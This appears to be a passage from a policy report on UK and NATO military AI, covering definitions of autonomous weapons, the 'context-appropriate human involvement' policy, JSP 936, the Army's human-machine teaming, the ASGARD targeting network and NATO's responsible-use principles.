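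The ministry defended keeping its own definition by pointing out, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, that the UN's group of experts had not agreed on one. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) records Lord Browne complaining in November that the government was "yet again" waiting for the experts and keeping its own wording in the meantime. The ministry was right that no agreed text existed, but the committee had asked for a definition that was the same as other countries' "or similar". Disagreement over the exact wording is a poor reason to keep a definition that excludes nearly everything under discussion.

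Article 36 welcomed Annex A as a subtle move away from the old definition, but did not want a hurried replacement. It advised the government to describe the human control that must be present in an attack instead of trying again to define the machine. It also wanted Britain to back negotiations on a treaty. Four years later the ministry shifted its attention from machines to people, though in looser terms than the campaigners had hoped for.

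### Context-appropriate human involvement

The UK Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, aiming to adopt AI "at pace and scale" and make the whole of defence "AI ready". The companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), made human-machine teaming the "default approach to AI adoption" and cited the 2018 note in which DCDC had offered the idea for discussion. The ministry expected teams to be more effective and easier to put right when something went wrong, and said that a more autonomous system was not necessarily more capable.

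For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time, or that people set its operating limits beforehand, such as where it may go, for how long and what it may attack. A British weapon therefore needs no human in or on the loop if the ministry judges that these earlier decisions provide enough control.

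The ministry's main reason was speed. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, it said, may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a ship that first detects it 30 kilometres away has less than 18 seconds to identify it, decide and shoot. A practised crew might manage that for one missile, but probably not for six arriving together. The ministry also objected to fixed limits in general, arguing that limits chosen early would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compared AI to electricity, saying that planners do not ask at the outset whether a new system can be safe just because it uses electricity.

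The ship example shows that a person should not have to approve every shot from every weapon. It is a much weaker argument for flexibility in all cases, because the ship's targets are missiles, few civilians are nearby and the engagement is over in seconds. A drone hunting vehicles at the edge of a town meets none of these conditions. The ministry did not discuss a fixed rule with an exception for shooting down incoming munitions, which would have covered the ship. The Pentagon's directive already treats some defensive systems separately.

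Annex C of the policy states that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement are "not acceptable", and that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". This resembles earlier promises, but a weapon is now unacceptable if human involvement is too limited, whether or not the weapon understands anything. The policy therefore applies to weapons that engineers can build today.

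The UK's promise of appropriate human involvement is somewhat circular. The Ministry of Defence decides case by case how much involvement is appropriate, so it will judge any weapon it fields to have enough and not to be fully autonomous. Outsiders can test that judgement only if they can see the reasons for it. The strongest outside check is the law of armed conflict, which the ministry applies to each new weapon through a formal legal review.

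The policy also contains five ethical principles for all military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Responsibility is the most relevant to control. Under this principle, nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of accountability, and the official who takes charge of a system should accept it only if satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. A panel of outside experts, including Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, helped write the principles but had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

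### "Proceed with Caution" and the refusal to define

In December 2023 a different Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution* after a year-long inquiry. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars, described the committee's members as drawn entirely from the "political and security establishment" and its conclusions as "hardly radical", but ministers still did not agree to everything the committee asked for.

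It wanted the government to adopt two working definitions "without further delay". A *fully* autonomous weapon would be one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". A *partially* autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging targets.

The UK's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejects both. Ministers argued that existing law already prohibited the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee. They feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that adversaries would ignore the treaty. They also objected that the definitions described what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a ban might cover a weapon that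 never behaved autonomously in practice.

The last objection has some merit. If engineers lock a gun's software so that a person must approve each shot, the gun could still count as fully autonomous under the committee's wording, because the underlying machine is capable of firing alone. But a few extra words about how forces have configured the weapon would fix that. Fear of a treaty seems to have mattered more, and that is a political reason unrelated to the definition's accuracy. In 2018 ministers had said they were waiting for an international definition, but now they saw danger in having one. Adopting the committee's wording might also have prevented them from saying that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, since a Phalanx in automatic mode arguably fits that wording.

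The committee had found "context-appropriate" control hard to define because it depends on factors such as how transparent the system is, how long it operates and how well its operator is trained. The government replied that the context includes a system's purpose, its surroundings, the threats it faces and the risks if it misbehaves, and that a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a complicated urban area. It defined human involvement as every point in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour.

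This idea of involvement is broad enough to include an engineer who set a confidence threshold in a laboratory three years before a strike. It is realistic, because such decisions shape what a weapon does. But it also makes the standard easier to satisfy on paper, because almost every weapon has had plenty of human involvement by the time it reaches a battlefield.

Ministers agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training. The committee asked for set thresholds that would trigger a new legal review of weapons that keep learning after deployment. The government promised only to repeat the review when an update made "material changes". It also declined to press for a new treaty, preferring existing law and the UN group.

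Peers disagreed about this when they debated the report in April 2024. Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about the lack of a definition because one might leave out developments nobody had anticipated, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reports that some peers wanted much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

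### What JSP 936 requires

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its detailed rules in November 2024 in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. As a joint service publication, it applies to the ministry and all the armed services. It uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

Nine months after refusing to define autonomous weapons, the ministry gave a working description of autonomous systems in general. It kept most of the old wording, but a system no longer has to understand intent and must instead be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators" (paragraph 32). A drone that can be told to search a valley for radars and attack them could qualify. The ministry can therefore call a weapon an autonomous system and still deny that it is a fully autonomous weapon. The old test was also becoming harder to apply,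 because AI models can now turn a plain-language order into a workable plan, and officials would have had to argue about whether that counts as understanding.

JSP 936 also makes clear that meaningful human control is the aim and context-appropriate human involvement is the means of achieving it.

For every agreed use of a system, projects must record where people exercise that involvement and who is accountable, and must review this if the use changes (58). They must analyse how people and AI divide tasks at each level of autonomy, to show that someone remains in control of the effects and accountable for them (125). Testers must try the system across its "operational design domain", the conditions it is built for, and show that it behaves safely when it encounters conditions outside them (170 and 171). Once the system is in service, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings. If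 it behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it (91).

Each of the ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence (99 and 100). The riskiest projects need approval from the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, a minister, while the organisation in charge can approve minor ones itself. The rating that decides who approves a project is based on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended (88). A dangerous system whose safeguards look strong on paper may therefore go to a less senior official than a system whose designers admit doubts about its safeguards.

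The directive allows some flexibility despite its many "musts". In the cover note, the ministry called it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk (17 and 18). JSP 936 also does not list forbidden weapons. The ministry reasoned that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and thought most concepts could be made acceptable.

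The rules are weakest on what DCDC called the illusion of a human decision, in which software filters the options until only one is left. When AI advises an operator, projects "should" identify other sources of information (42) and an expert "should" check the AI's output before a risky decision (180), but neither step is compulsory.

### One weapon from design to debrief

If human involvement is spread over a system's whole life, many people share control of it. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a conference paper by Dstl researchers Boardman and McNeish, traces that control from the first design to the review after a mission. The paper draws on the work of a NATO research group and is not ministry policy. It does not work through a particular weapon, but its stages are easier to follow with an example, such as a hypothetical British drone that searches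 a set area for enemy air-defence radars and dives into any it finds.

| Stage | Who decides | What they decide about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Officials who write the requirements, and the manufacturer's engineers | Which radar signals it may attack, whether an operator can call off a dive, and what it does if jamming cuts the link |
| Testing | Test teams, legal reviewers and the officials who accept the risk | Whether it can tell a military radar from an airport's, whether trained operators can predict its behaviour, and in what conditions forces may use it |
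| Deployment: training and mission planning | The commander, with legal and intelligence advisers | Whether to use it here at all, and the area, time limit and permitted targets |
| Use | The operator, under the rules of engagement | Whether to launch and, while the link holds, whether to restrict or abort the mission |
| Debrief | The unit, the engineers and policy staff | Whether it behaved as expected, and whether to retrain, restrict or withdraw it |

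Suppose the commander allows a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour, and jamming cuts the link after five minutes. The operator can no longer intervene, so the only remaining human control comes from choices other people made earlier. That may be enough to satisfy the 2022 policy. Forty minutes into the mission, an enemy crew parks a radar beside a clinic, and the drone attacks the radar. The commander could not have known about the radar when planning the mission. If the limit had been ten minutes, the drone would have stopped searching before the radar arrived.

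Limits on time and area can thus replace much of the supervision, but only if they are tight enough. Boardman and McNeish include a sample requirement that a system must give trained people enough information to understand the likely situation during the period when it will act unsupervised. They left the thresholds for "sufficiently accurate" understanding and "sufficient time" blank so that each project can work out its own. Setting these thresholds is the hardest part of the policy, since an hour may be reasonable over open sea while ten minutes may be too long near a town.

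The example also shows how the wrong person can be blamed. The operator is the most visible human, but had the least influence over what happened at the clinic. Boardman and McNeish mention the risk of a "moral crumple zone", a person who is part of the system mainly to satisfy policy or absorb the blame, with little power to change the outcome. The record of responsibilities in JSP 936 could prevent this if the project team writes it before the launch.

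Boardman and McNeish also think it will be hard to reassess control quickly during an operation. If engineers retrain the drone overnight to recognise a new radar, much of the testing and planning needs repeating before morning.

### Faster adoption in 2025 and 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence spent 2025 putting the directive into practice. UK Defence Journal, citing the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reported that every major organisation within the ministry had appointed its responsible officer. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes, however, that JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate" but that supplier contracts do not yet put this in concrete terms. Monitoring matters because a model that passed its tests can become less accurate within months as the enemy adapts.

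In June 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, and the department's senior leaders wrote to all staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), announces a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI". Only one line among its dozens of actions is about developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework. The letter calls for responsible and ethical use but does not mention human control, human-machine teaming or context-appropriate involvement. It also does not withdraw the 2022 policy, so the published standard appears unchanged.

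One of the taskforce's four priorities is swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. That standard will be hard to meet with a large swarm, because people will have to exercise most of their control through the limits they set before launch.

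## The British Army's human-machine teams, from trials to targeting

In January 2022 the British Army published *Generating Human-Machine Teams*, a plan for putting drones and ground robots into its fighting units. It assigned units and dates to an idea the 2018 concept note had left open-ended. Three years later the Army's priority became a computer network that finds targets and matches them to weapons, and the meaning of "team" began to change.

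### Three kinds of team

The Army labelled the paper a draft, but meant it to shape equipment programmes up to 2035. In the paper, "RAS" stands for "robotics and autonomous systems", whereas in the 2018 note it stood for "remote and automated systems". The Army's term includes the software, data and networks that support a robot, as well as planning tools that don't involve one.

For a paper with that title, the definition of a human-machine team is surprisingly poor. The Army took the glossary entry from the 2018 note. According to the entry, teaming "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of robots and AI, and identifies how to gain an advantage "through human-machine teams". That describes the purpose of the 2018 note and explains the term by repeating it. The three kinds of team that the Army expected to build are more informative:

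- **Enhanced teams** add machines to a unit that already exists. Soldiers use the machines as tools and control them directly, which takes a lot of attention.
- **Integrated teams** include machines in the unit's design from the start. Soldiers give the machines tasks and leave more of the work to them as trust grows.
- **Supervised teams** rely on machines that outperform people at the job. Soldiers only watch over them, to keep "meaningful human control".

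In this scheme, whether a machine is a tool or a teammate depends on how good it is and how much soldiers trust it. The Army expected tools to become teammates over time.

It set three dates. By 2025 a light brigade, meaning a few thousand soldiers without heavy armour, would have its own small drones and robots, linked by a radio network. By 2030 the Army would have brigades of medium-weight vehicles and robots able to fight dispersed and far from support. By 2035 machines would be working at every level of a division, which contains several brigades. The first two dates correspond to enhanced and integrated teams, but the Army gave no date for supervised teams.

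Machines would also take on increasingly dangerous work, starting with supplies, then surveillance, and finally support for firing weapons. This order is sensible because an armed robot that misidentifies someone may kill the wrong person, which is worse than a supply robot getting lost with some of the unit's ammunition.

The Army wanted human-machine teams to give it more fighting power without more soldiers, let it act faster than the enemy, and reduce casualties. It expected "metal before flesh", or sending machines ahead of soldiers, to become normal. The Army's main evidence was the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones and precision weapons to defeat better-trained Armenian troops in prepared positions. It also pointed to the tank, which disappointed in 1916 but succeeded in 1939 after German commanders had worked out a new way of fighting with it. Planners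 chose the tank as an example after it had succeeded, as they did with the naval aircraft in the 2018 note.

### What the Army expected to go wrong

Trust is the first obstacle in the paper. The Army wanted to optimise trust rather than maximise it, because soldiers who trust a machine too much come to rely on something they don't understand, and those who trust it too little don't use it. It also thought trust was needed at three levels: soldiers must trust the machines, military regulators must trust the soldiers enough to give them permission, and the public must trust the regulators. If trust failed at any level, a system would not be used, however well it worked.

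One chart in the paper shows trust rising steadily with technology, while the burden on the user falls from "significant" to "minimised". This fits badly with the idea that the best level of trust depends on how reliable a machine is in a particular setting. On that view, trust should sometimes fall, for example when the enemy learns to jam the machine. The Army also treated light supervision mainly as a benefit, despite DCDC's warning that people make poor monitors.

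The other obstacles are more practical:

- **Power.** Sensors and computers drain the same batteries that move the robot. A vehicle that runs its cameras and image recognition all night will not travel as far in the morning.
- **Data links.** The teams depend on "sufficiently robust and reliable" communications, which an enemy will try to jam.
- **Deception.** Machines have no "sense" or "suspicion", so they may not notice when someone is tampering with them or feeding them false data.
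- **Testing and permission.** Regulators are used to checking a finished product. A robot whose software changes every month needs a much quicker process.
- **Procurement.** The Army was used to buying custom-built hardware and keeping it for decades. It would have to buy commercial software and keep replacing it.

The Army promised that commanders would remain "wholly accountable" for what the machines did and that military systems would always have a "safety catch". It wanted to set the level of autonomy by how complicated the mission and surroundings were and by how far the machine was from human control. Using distance in this way can conflict with the promise of a safety catch. A robot far from its operator needs more autonomy because it is more likely to lose its link, but losing the link also makes it harder for a person to apply the safety catch.

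### Trials and a £300 million ceiling

The Army had tested robots for several years before it wrote the plan. In late 2018 it held Autonomous Warrior, that year's main warfighting experiment, on Salisbury Plain. Soldiers worked with dozens of prototype drones and ground vehicles, and a main interest was carrying supplies over the last and most dangerous stretch to troops in contact with the enemy. Later projects covered ground vehicles for infantry platoons (the Robotic Platoon Vehicle), drones small enough to hold in one hand, and uncrewed resupply (Theseus).

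The Ministry of Defence's *Human Machine Teaming (HMT)* (2022), a notice inviting companies to bid, lists these later projects as the experience to build on. The ministry wanted three more years of work to produce "sufficient evidence" for weighing costs against benefits and deciding where to invest. So after more than three years of experiments, it was apparently still unsure which machines were worth buying in quantity.

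A trial can easily show that a robot works without showing that a unit is better off with it. Suppose a platoon of 30 receives two ground robots. Two soldiers drive them, and two more protect the drivers, who are looking at screens. The robots must then contribute more than those four soldiers would have done. Soldiers' opinions of the equipment are useful, but they aren't enough to establish whether the robots do. The Army would need similar platoons to attempt the same mission several times, with and without robots, against opponents who are trying to jam the radios.

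The best result in the Army swarming trial mentioned earlier was six drones per operator. That is a real gain for a platoon, but it falls far short of the 2035 vision, in which "small, cheaper and plentiful" machines replace many of the soldiers.

The 2022 notice opened a *framework*, under which the ministry approves a pool of suppliers and then runs quick competitions among them. It had four parts, covering hardware, software, professional services such as safety and ethics, and networks. The Expeditionary Robotics Centre of Expertise, a defence procurement team, ran the framework, which was worth up to £300 million over three years.

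That figure is the maximum that could be spent, not the amount spent. The UK Ministry of Defence called it "headroom" when it reopened the framework to new suppliers in April 2024, and described the purpose as experiments and "small-scale procurement". The framework then had a year left, with an option to extend it to March 2026. Neither notice lists purchases, because each contract came later through its own competition. The framework's terms suggest it was designed to buy small quantities of many products. That suits an army still choosing what to buy, but it was a poor fit for equipping a whole brigade by 2025.

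### The 20-40-40 mix

The government's Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, gave the Army a simpler formula. Crewed vehicles and aircraft would make up 20 per cent of the force. Reusable machines, such as drones that usually come back, would make up 40 per cent, and expendable ones, such as shells, missiles and drones that destroy themselves on impact, would make up the other 40 per cent. The people in the crewed vehicles and aircraft would direct much of the rest.

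It is not obvious what the percentages measure, but they make more sense as shares of the damage the force can do than as a count of objects. If they were a count, an army with 200 tanks and 400 reusable drones would need only 400 shells, missiles and one-way drones, and its guns could fire that many shells in a day. If they are shares of damage, a tank regiment that does most of its killing through drones would fit the formula, even if tanks remained its most expensive equipment.

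*The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), which sets out how the government will pay for the review, keeps the three categories and calls them "survivable", "attritable" and "consumable". The passage describing them contains no percentages. Most of the money for land equipment still goes to crewed systems. From 2026 to 2030, the Ajax, Boxer and Challenger 3 vehicles, close-support artillery and the Apache, Chinook and new medium helicopters together receive about £9.2 billion. Drones, ground robots, cheap expendable systems and the ASGARD targeting project receive about £1.6 billion.

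The comparison is rough, since a tank costs far more than a drone and many missiles and shells are in a separate munitions budget. But it is consistent with what General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the review, told Forces News a year later. In *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*, he said that the Army knew how it wanted to fight but had money "roughly for about the first 20%", apparently meaning the crewed part. He thought the Army needed perhaps another £500 million a year to move faster.

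### The Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD

Drones that find targets are of limited use if their reports take an hour to reach a gun. The review therefore proposed a Digital Targeting Web linking "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors". Sensors detect things, deciders work out what they are and what to do about them, and effectors act, usually by blowing up the target but sometimes by jamming or hacking it. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced more than £1 billion for the web in May 2025. It gives the example of a ship or satellite spotting a threat, which an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables.

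*Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a commentary from the London defence research institute RUSI, describes the web as a "broad conceptual framing" for targeting systems that the services already have or are developing separately. Nobody can buy it as a single product. The Royal Navy and Royal Air Force have their own projects, and the Army's is ASGARD.

ASGARD moved fast by the standards of defence procurement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the government announced the project in October 2024, awarded contracts in January 2025 and had a prototype in Estonia four months later. The prototype went to a large exercise with the troops Britain keeps there as part of NATO's defence of the Baltic states. More than 2,500 British soldiers and 300 vehicles took part, but the investment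 plan mentions only "elements" of ASGARD there, so those numbers do not indicate how many people used it.

The Army calls the resulting style of fighting "recce-strike". Reconnaissance and long-range weapons work as one system to hit the enemy before the two sides meet. The ministry wants this at every level from a corps, which may contain tens of thousands of soldiers, down to a platoon. The 2022 plan had put supplies first and machine support for firing weapons last. ASGARD brought targeting forward, largely because of the war in Ukraine, where both armies were using drones to find and strike each other every day.

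### One engagement

POST, the research office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, describes a hypothetical engagement in which a ground radar picks up what may be an enemy tank. A system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which might be a friendly tank, an armed drone or artillery. The example ends before anyone orders the strike. In POST's other example, drones attack a British island base, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down.

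To show who does what in the tank example, suppose the radar has detected 60 moving objects in an hour, most of them civilian cars.

1. **Detection.** Software discards signals that are too weak or too slow. A person set the threshold earlier, perhaps months ago.
2. **Sorting.** Software classes 50 of the 60 objects as civilian, nine as uncertain and one as a probable tank. It puts the tank at the top of the list.
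3. **Checking.** The system suggests sending a drone to look at the tank, and the commander agrees. This is the first decision that a person makes during the engagement.
4. **Confirmation.** The drone sends back pictures, with a box drawn around the vehicle and a label. An officer looks at the pictures and accepts or rejects the label.
5. **Matching.** Software compares the weapons in range by speed, stocks and likely damage, and recommends an artillery battery.
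6. **Authorisation.** The officer approves the strike, picks another weapon or refuses.

A person can stop this engagement at three points, which is more control than the phrase "human in the loop" guarantees. But all three decisions concern only one of the 60 objects. If one of the nine uncertain objects was a rocket launcher, the officer never considered it. If the tank's crew had abandoned it the day before, or was trying to surrender, the officer would have to notice that in the pictures, because the software only identified the vehicle as a tank.

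The Army's 2022 paper contains an artist's impression of a display a soldier might use. One label reads "confirmed threat" and gives a map position with "25% collateral damage". Another describes a robot with a heavy machine gun and the words "engagement authorised". A soldier could not tell from the display who confirmed the threat, or whether 25 per cent is the chance of harming a civilian or the share of the damage that would fall on civilians. A soldier who had to act on such a label would be trusting the people and software that produced it.

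The ministry's description of the web has a similar gap. According to the investment plan, the web creates "choice and speed in deciding how to degrade or destroy an identified target". On that wording, the choice is which weapon to use against a target that has already been identified. British policy still requires context-appropriate human involvement, and the officer in the example has the authority to refuse. The practical issue is whether the officer has enough time to find a reason to refuse.

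### From hours to minutes

In July 2025 General Sir Roly Walker, then head of the Army, said that ASGARD "helps double our lethality" and that what had taken hours "now takes minutes". An official at DE&S, the ministry's procurement agency, also credited ASGARD with doubling the Army's lethality. The announcement with Walker's remarks describes the trials as successful but does not give the number of engagements or the starting or finishing times.

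The claim about speed is plausible. Much of the delay in older targeting comes from people retyping map positions, waiting for a radio channel or calling round to find a free battery, and software is good at removing such delays. An exercise may still overstate the system's performance, since the headquarters is not being shelled and the jamming may be weaker than a real enemy's.

Faster machinery also puts pressure on the officer to decide faster, even if nobody planned it. Suppose an engagement takes 60 minutes from detection to strike and an officer spends four of those minutes, or 7 per cent of the total, deciding. If software cuts the other 56 minutes to two, the engagement takes six minutes and the officer's decision makes up two-thirds of it. Halving the time again would require shortening the decision.

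Volume has a similar effect. An officer who takes four minutes per target can handle 15 an hour. If the network starts sending 30, the ministry can provide a second officer, let half the targets wait, or allow the time per target to fall to two minutes. Adding an officer preserves the quality of the decisions but uses more of the people that automation was supposed to free. The 2018 note described the same span-of-control limit for drones.

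Lethality is harder to assess because the official claims do not define it. It could mean targets destroyed per day, per soldier or per pound spent, or enemy losses compared with British ones. Doubling the speed of targeting does not by itself double any of these. For example, a battery with 12 missiles can destroy about 12 targets, however quickly the targets are identified.

In RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* (2025), Matthew Savill, the institute's director of military sciences, asked what the review meant by making the Army ten times more lethal. The head of the Army had already promised to double its combat power by 2027 and double it again by 2030, and Savill could not see how the two targets fitted together. The two doublings would give a fourfold increase, so a tenfold increase would require a further gain of two and a half times.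 The ministry later gave a period of ten years, which answers part of the question, but without an agreed unit of lethality, nobody could show that the Army had missed the target. Savill also warned that the review as a whole had so few benchmarks that almost any noticeable change could count as transformation.

Analysts also disagree about how new the web is. Savill compared the review's vision with Network Enabled Capability, a British programme of the early 2000s that also promised to connect sensors to weapons. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Savill, found no consensus within British defence on how much the web changes, according to UK Defence Journal. One senior policymaker told them that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different". But cheap drones now give the Army far more sensors than it had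 in 2003, and software can pick out a vehicle in their video, which used to need a person at every screen.

The three analysts were more worried about what commanders would measure. They argued that a goal such as a set number of targets in a set time may make a force more lethal, but "risks excising the human perceptions, judgements, reactions and ingenuity" that win wars. The objection is as much military as ethical, because a headquarters that counts targets will tend to prefer those that are easy to find, and an enemy who understands this can supply many decoys.

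### What existed by late 2026

ASGARD is the most advanced part. When the ministry published its investment plan on 30 June 2026, the British force in Estonia was already using ASGARD, and the ministry had spent more than £100 million on it. The plan adds £370 million over four years. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that the Army also used ASGARD's targeting web in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, with hundreds of soldiers taking part.

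Ground robots joined the network later in the year, during Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. Szondy (2026) reports in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* that two tracked Gereon robots from ARX Robotics acted as forward scouts and linked up with ASGARD and the HX-2, a one-way attack drone. The headline presents the tenfold improvement as fact, but West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*, attributes the figure to ARX, which sells the robots. One exercise with two robots is enough to show that the connection works, but not how much faster a brigade would fight.

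| Project | Promise | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Prototype in 2025, then expansion to larger headquarters | In use in Estonia, with funding to 2030 |
| Digital Targeting Web | First usable version in 2026, the web itself in 2027 | Foundations in place, with full operating capability planned for 2030 to 2035 |
| Ground robots | Robots and drones in a light brigade by 2025 | Two robots on the network in Kenya, and £150 million to "commence" rapid development and production |
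| Project CORVUS, long-range surveillance drones | Up to 24 by 2029 | Funded |
| Project NYX, armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters | Autonomous drones alongside crewed helicopters | £220 million over four years |

The wider web depends on other projects. The ministry described a secret-level cloud computing service as the web's foundation, and in June promised a first version "later in 2026". POST noted that the Digital Backbone, the shared network underneath, was running behind schedule. Barrons thought officials believed they were about halfway to the web's first stage. The investment plan raised the web's funding to £1.8 billion over four years, with another £5.5 billion for the backbone.

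The fullest outside assessment is RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by Noah Sylvia, published on 3 November 2026. It concluded that the initiative had laid strong foundations but that gaps remained in its implementation. It recommended giving the web's leaders more authority over budgets, publishing the technical standards that suppliers have to meet and addressing a shortage of digital skills. It also recommended testing the system "at realistic scale" and checking its effect on the battlefield as well as whether the data flows, which would provide the evidence missing from the claims about doubled lethality.

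The ministers responsible have also changed. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that John Healey, who launched the web, resigned as defence secretary over the summer, and that his successor, Dan Jarvis, was soon replaced by Wes Streeting. Jarvis had signed the foreword to the investment plan. The plan commits the ministry to reporting its progress to Parliament each year, starting by July 2027, which may do more for continuity than the support of any one minister.

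### A partner or a network

In the 2022 paper, a human-machine team was a visible group of soldiers and robots, with the robots carrying ammunition or scouting the next street. In the 2025 review, as summarised in *UK SDR 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025), human-machine teaming is one of the ways in which "deciders" analyse information. The person is now more likely to be at a screen, looking at a list the machine produced.

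The robots in Kenya show the difference. A scout robot in an enhanced team sends its reports to the soldiers it travels with. They know the ground, can see when the robot is stuck behind a wall, and after a few weeks have a fair idea of what it gets wrong. A robot that feeds ASGARD sends its reports to people who may be many kilometres away and may never have seen it. They have a much wider choice of weapons but lack the familiarity that DCDC considered one of the main sources of trust. The soldiers near the robot could pass on what they know if the network has a way to carry that information and somebody asks for it.

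The ministry still plans teams like those in the 2022 paper. Project NYX would have an Apache crew supervise armed drones, and the ministry wants medium-sized ground robots to directly support troops in close combat. After 2030, it plans to pair autonomous systems with combat vehicles and soldiers on foot. Most of these teams are still to come, but the network is already in use.

In targeting, soldiers increasingly approve what a network proposes. An officer can still have real control if they regularly reject proposals and have the information to do it well. The Army could measure this in an exercise by adding false targets to the list, such as an abandoned tank or a school bus with a hot engine, and counting how many the officers catch when working at different speeds. It would learn more about the team from this than from the time between detection and strike.

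## NATO's AI strategies and its autonomy plan

The British troops who use ASGARD in Estonia serve beside soldiers from other allied countries, each with its own rules on AI. NATO has tried to give the allies a common starting point in three documents: an AI strategy in October 2021, an Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022 and a revised AI strategy in July 2024. Only short summaries are public, and the full documents may cover points the summaries leave out. The summaries are therefore better evidence of what NATO wants to be known for than of everything the allies agreed.

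### Six principles and one drone

The 2021 strategy had four aims: to encourage responsible use of AI, speed up its adoption, protect allied AI from interference and guard against hostile uses. NATO put six Principles of Responsible Use "at the forefront" of the strategy. The principles cover every type of AI application, from translation tools to weapons, throughout its life cycle.

The principles are short and general, so an example helps. Suppose an ally flies an unarmed reconnaissance drone near NATO's eastern border. The drone plans its own route, picks out military vehicles in its video and sends their positions to a multinational headquarters.

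- **Lawfulness.** Developers and users must follow national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, "as applicable". The operators need permission to fly where they do and a legal basis for storing video of people's homes. If the headquarters uses the reports to choose targets, the attacks must be lawful too. "As applicable" matters because the allies have not all ratified the same treaties.
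- **Responsibility and accountability.** People must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human must be clearly responsible. If the drone reports a tractor as a rocket launcher and a battery fires at it, investigators should be able to name the officer who accepted the report and the official who approved the drone for this work.
- **Explainability and traceability.** The system must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". An analyst should be able to see the picture behind each label, and engineers should be able to find out which version of the software produced it. NATO lets review procedures supply some of this transparency, which is realistic, because nobody can fully explain why a neural network chose a particular label. Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from NATO headquarters, still listed the "black box" among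 the main challenges.
- **Reliability.** The system must have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testers must check it within them. If they tried the drone only over open fields in summer, flying it over snowy forest in January would be a new use that needs new tests.
- **Governability.** People must be able to interact appropriately with the drone, notice when it goes wrong and do something about it.
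- **Bias mitigation.** Developers must try to minimise unintended bias. NATO's own examples are gender and ethnicity, which hardly matter to software that looks for vehicles. A likelier problem is that most of the training pictures show tanks in the open, so the software misses tanks under camouflage nets.

NATO's six AI principles draw heavily on the five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) says they "strongly reflect" the American list, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes the two sets as relatively similar. The most obvious addition is lawfulness, which has no separate heading in the American list. NATO called its principles a "baseline" and stated that they do not supersede anyone's existing obligations, so allies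 could keep any principles of their own.

### What governability asks for

Governability is the principle most closely related to the debate over human control. It requires AI applications to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system behaves in unintended ways.

NATO seems to have added the reference to human-machine interaction itself. The Pentagon's version, as *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) paraphrases it, covers unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, but not human-machine interaction. The UN guiding principles of 2019 had already used that phrase.

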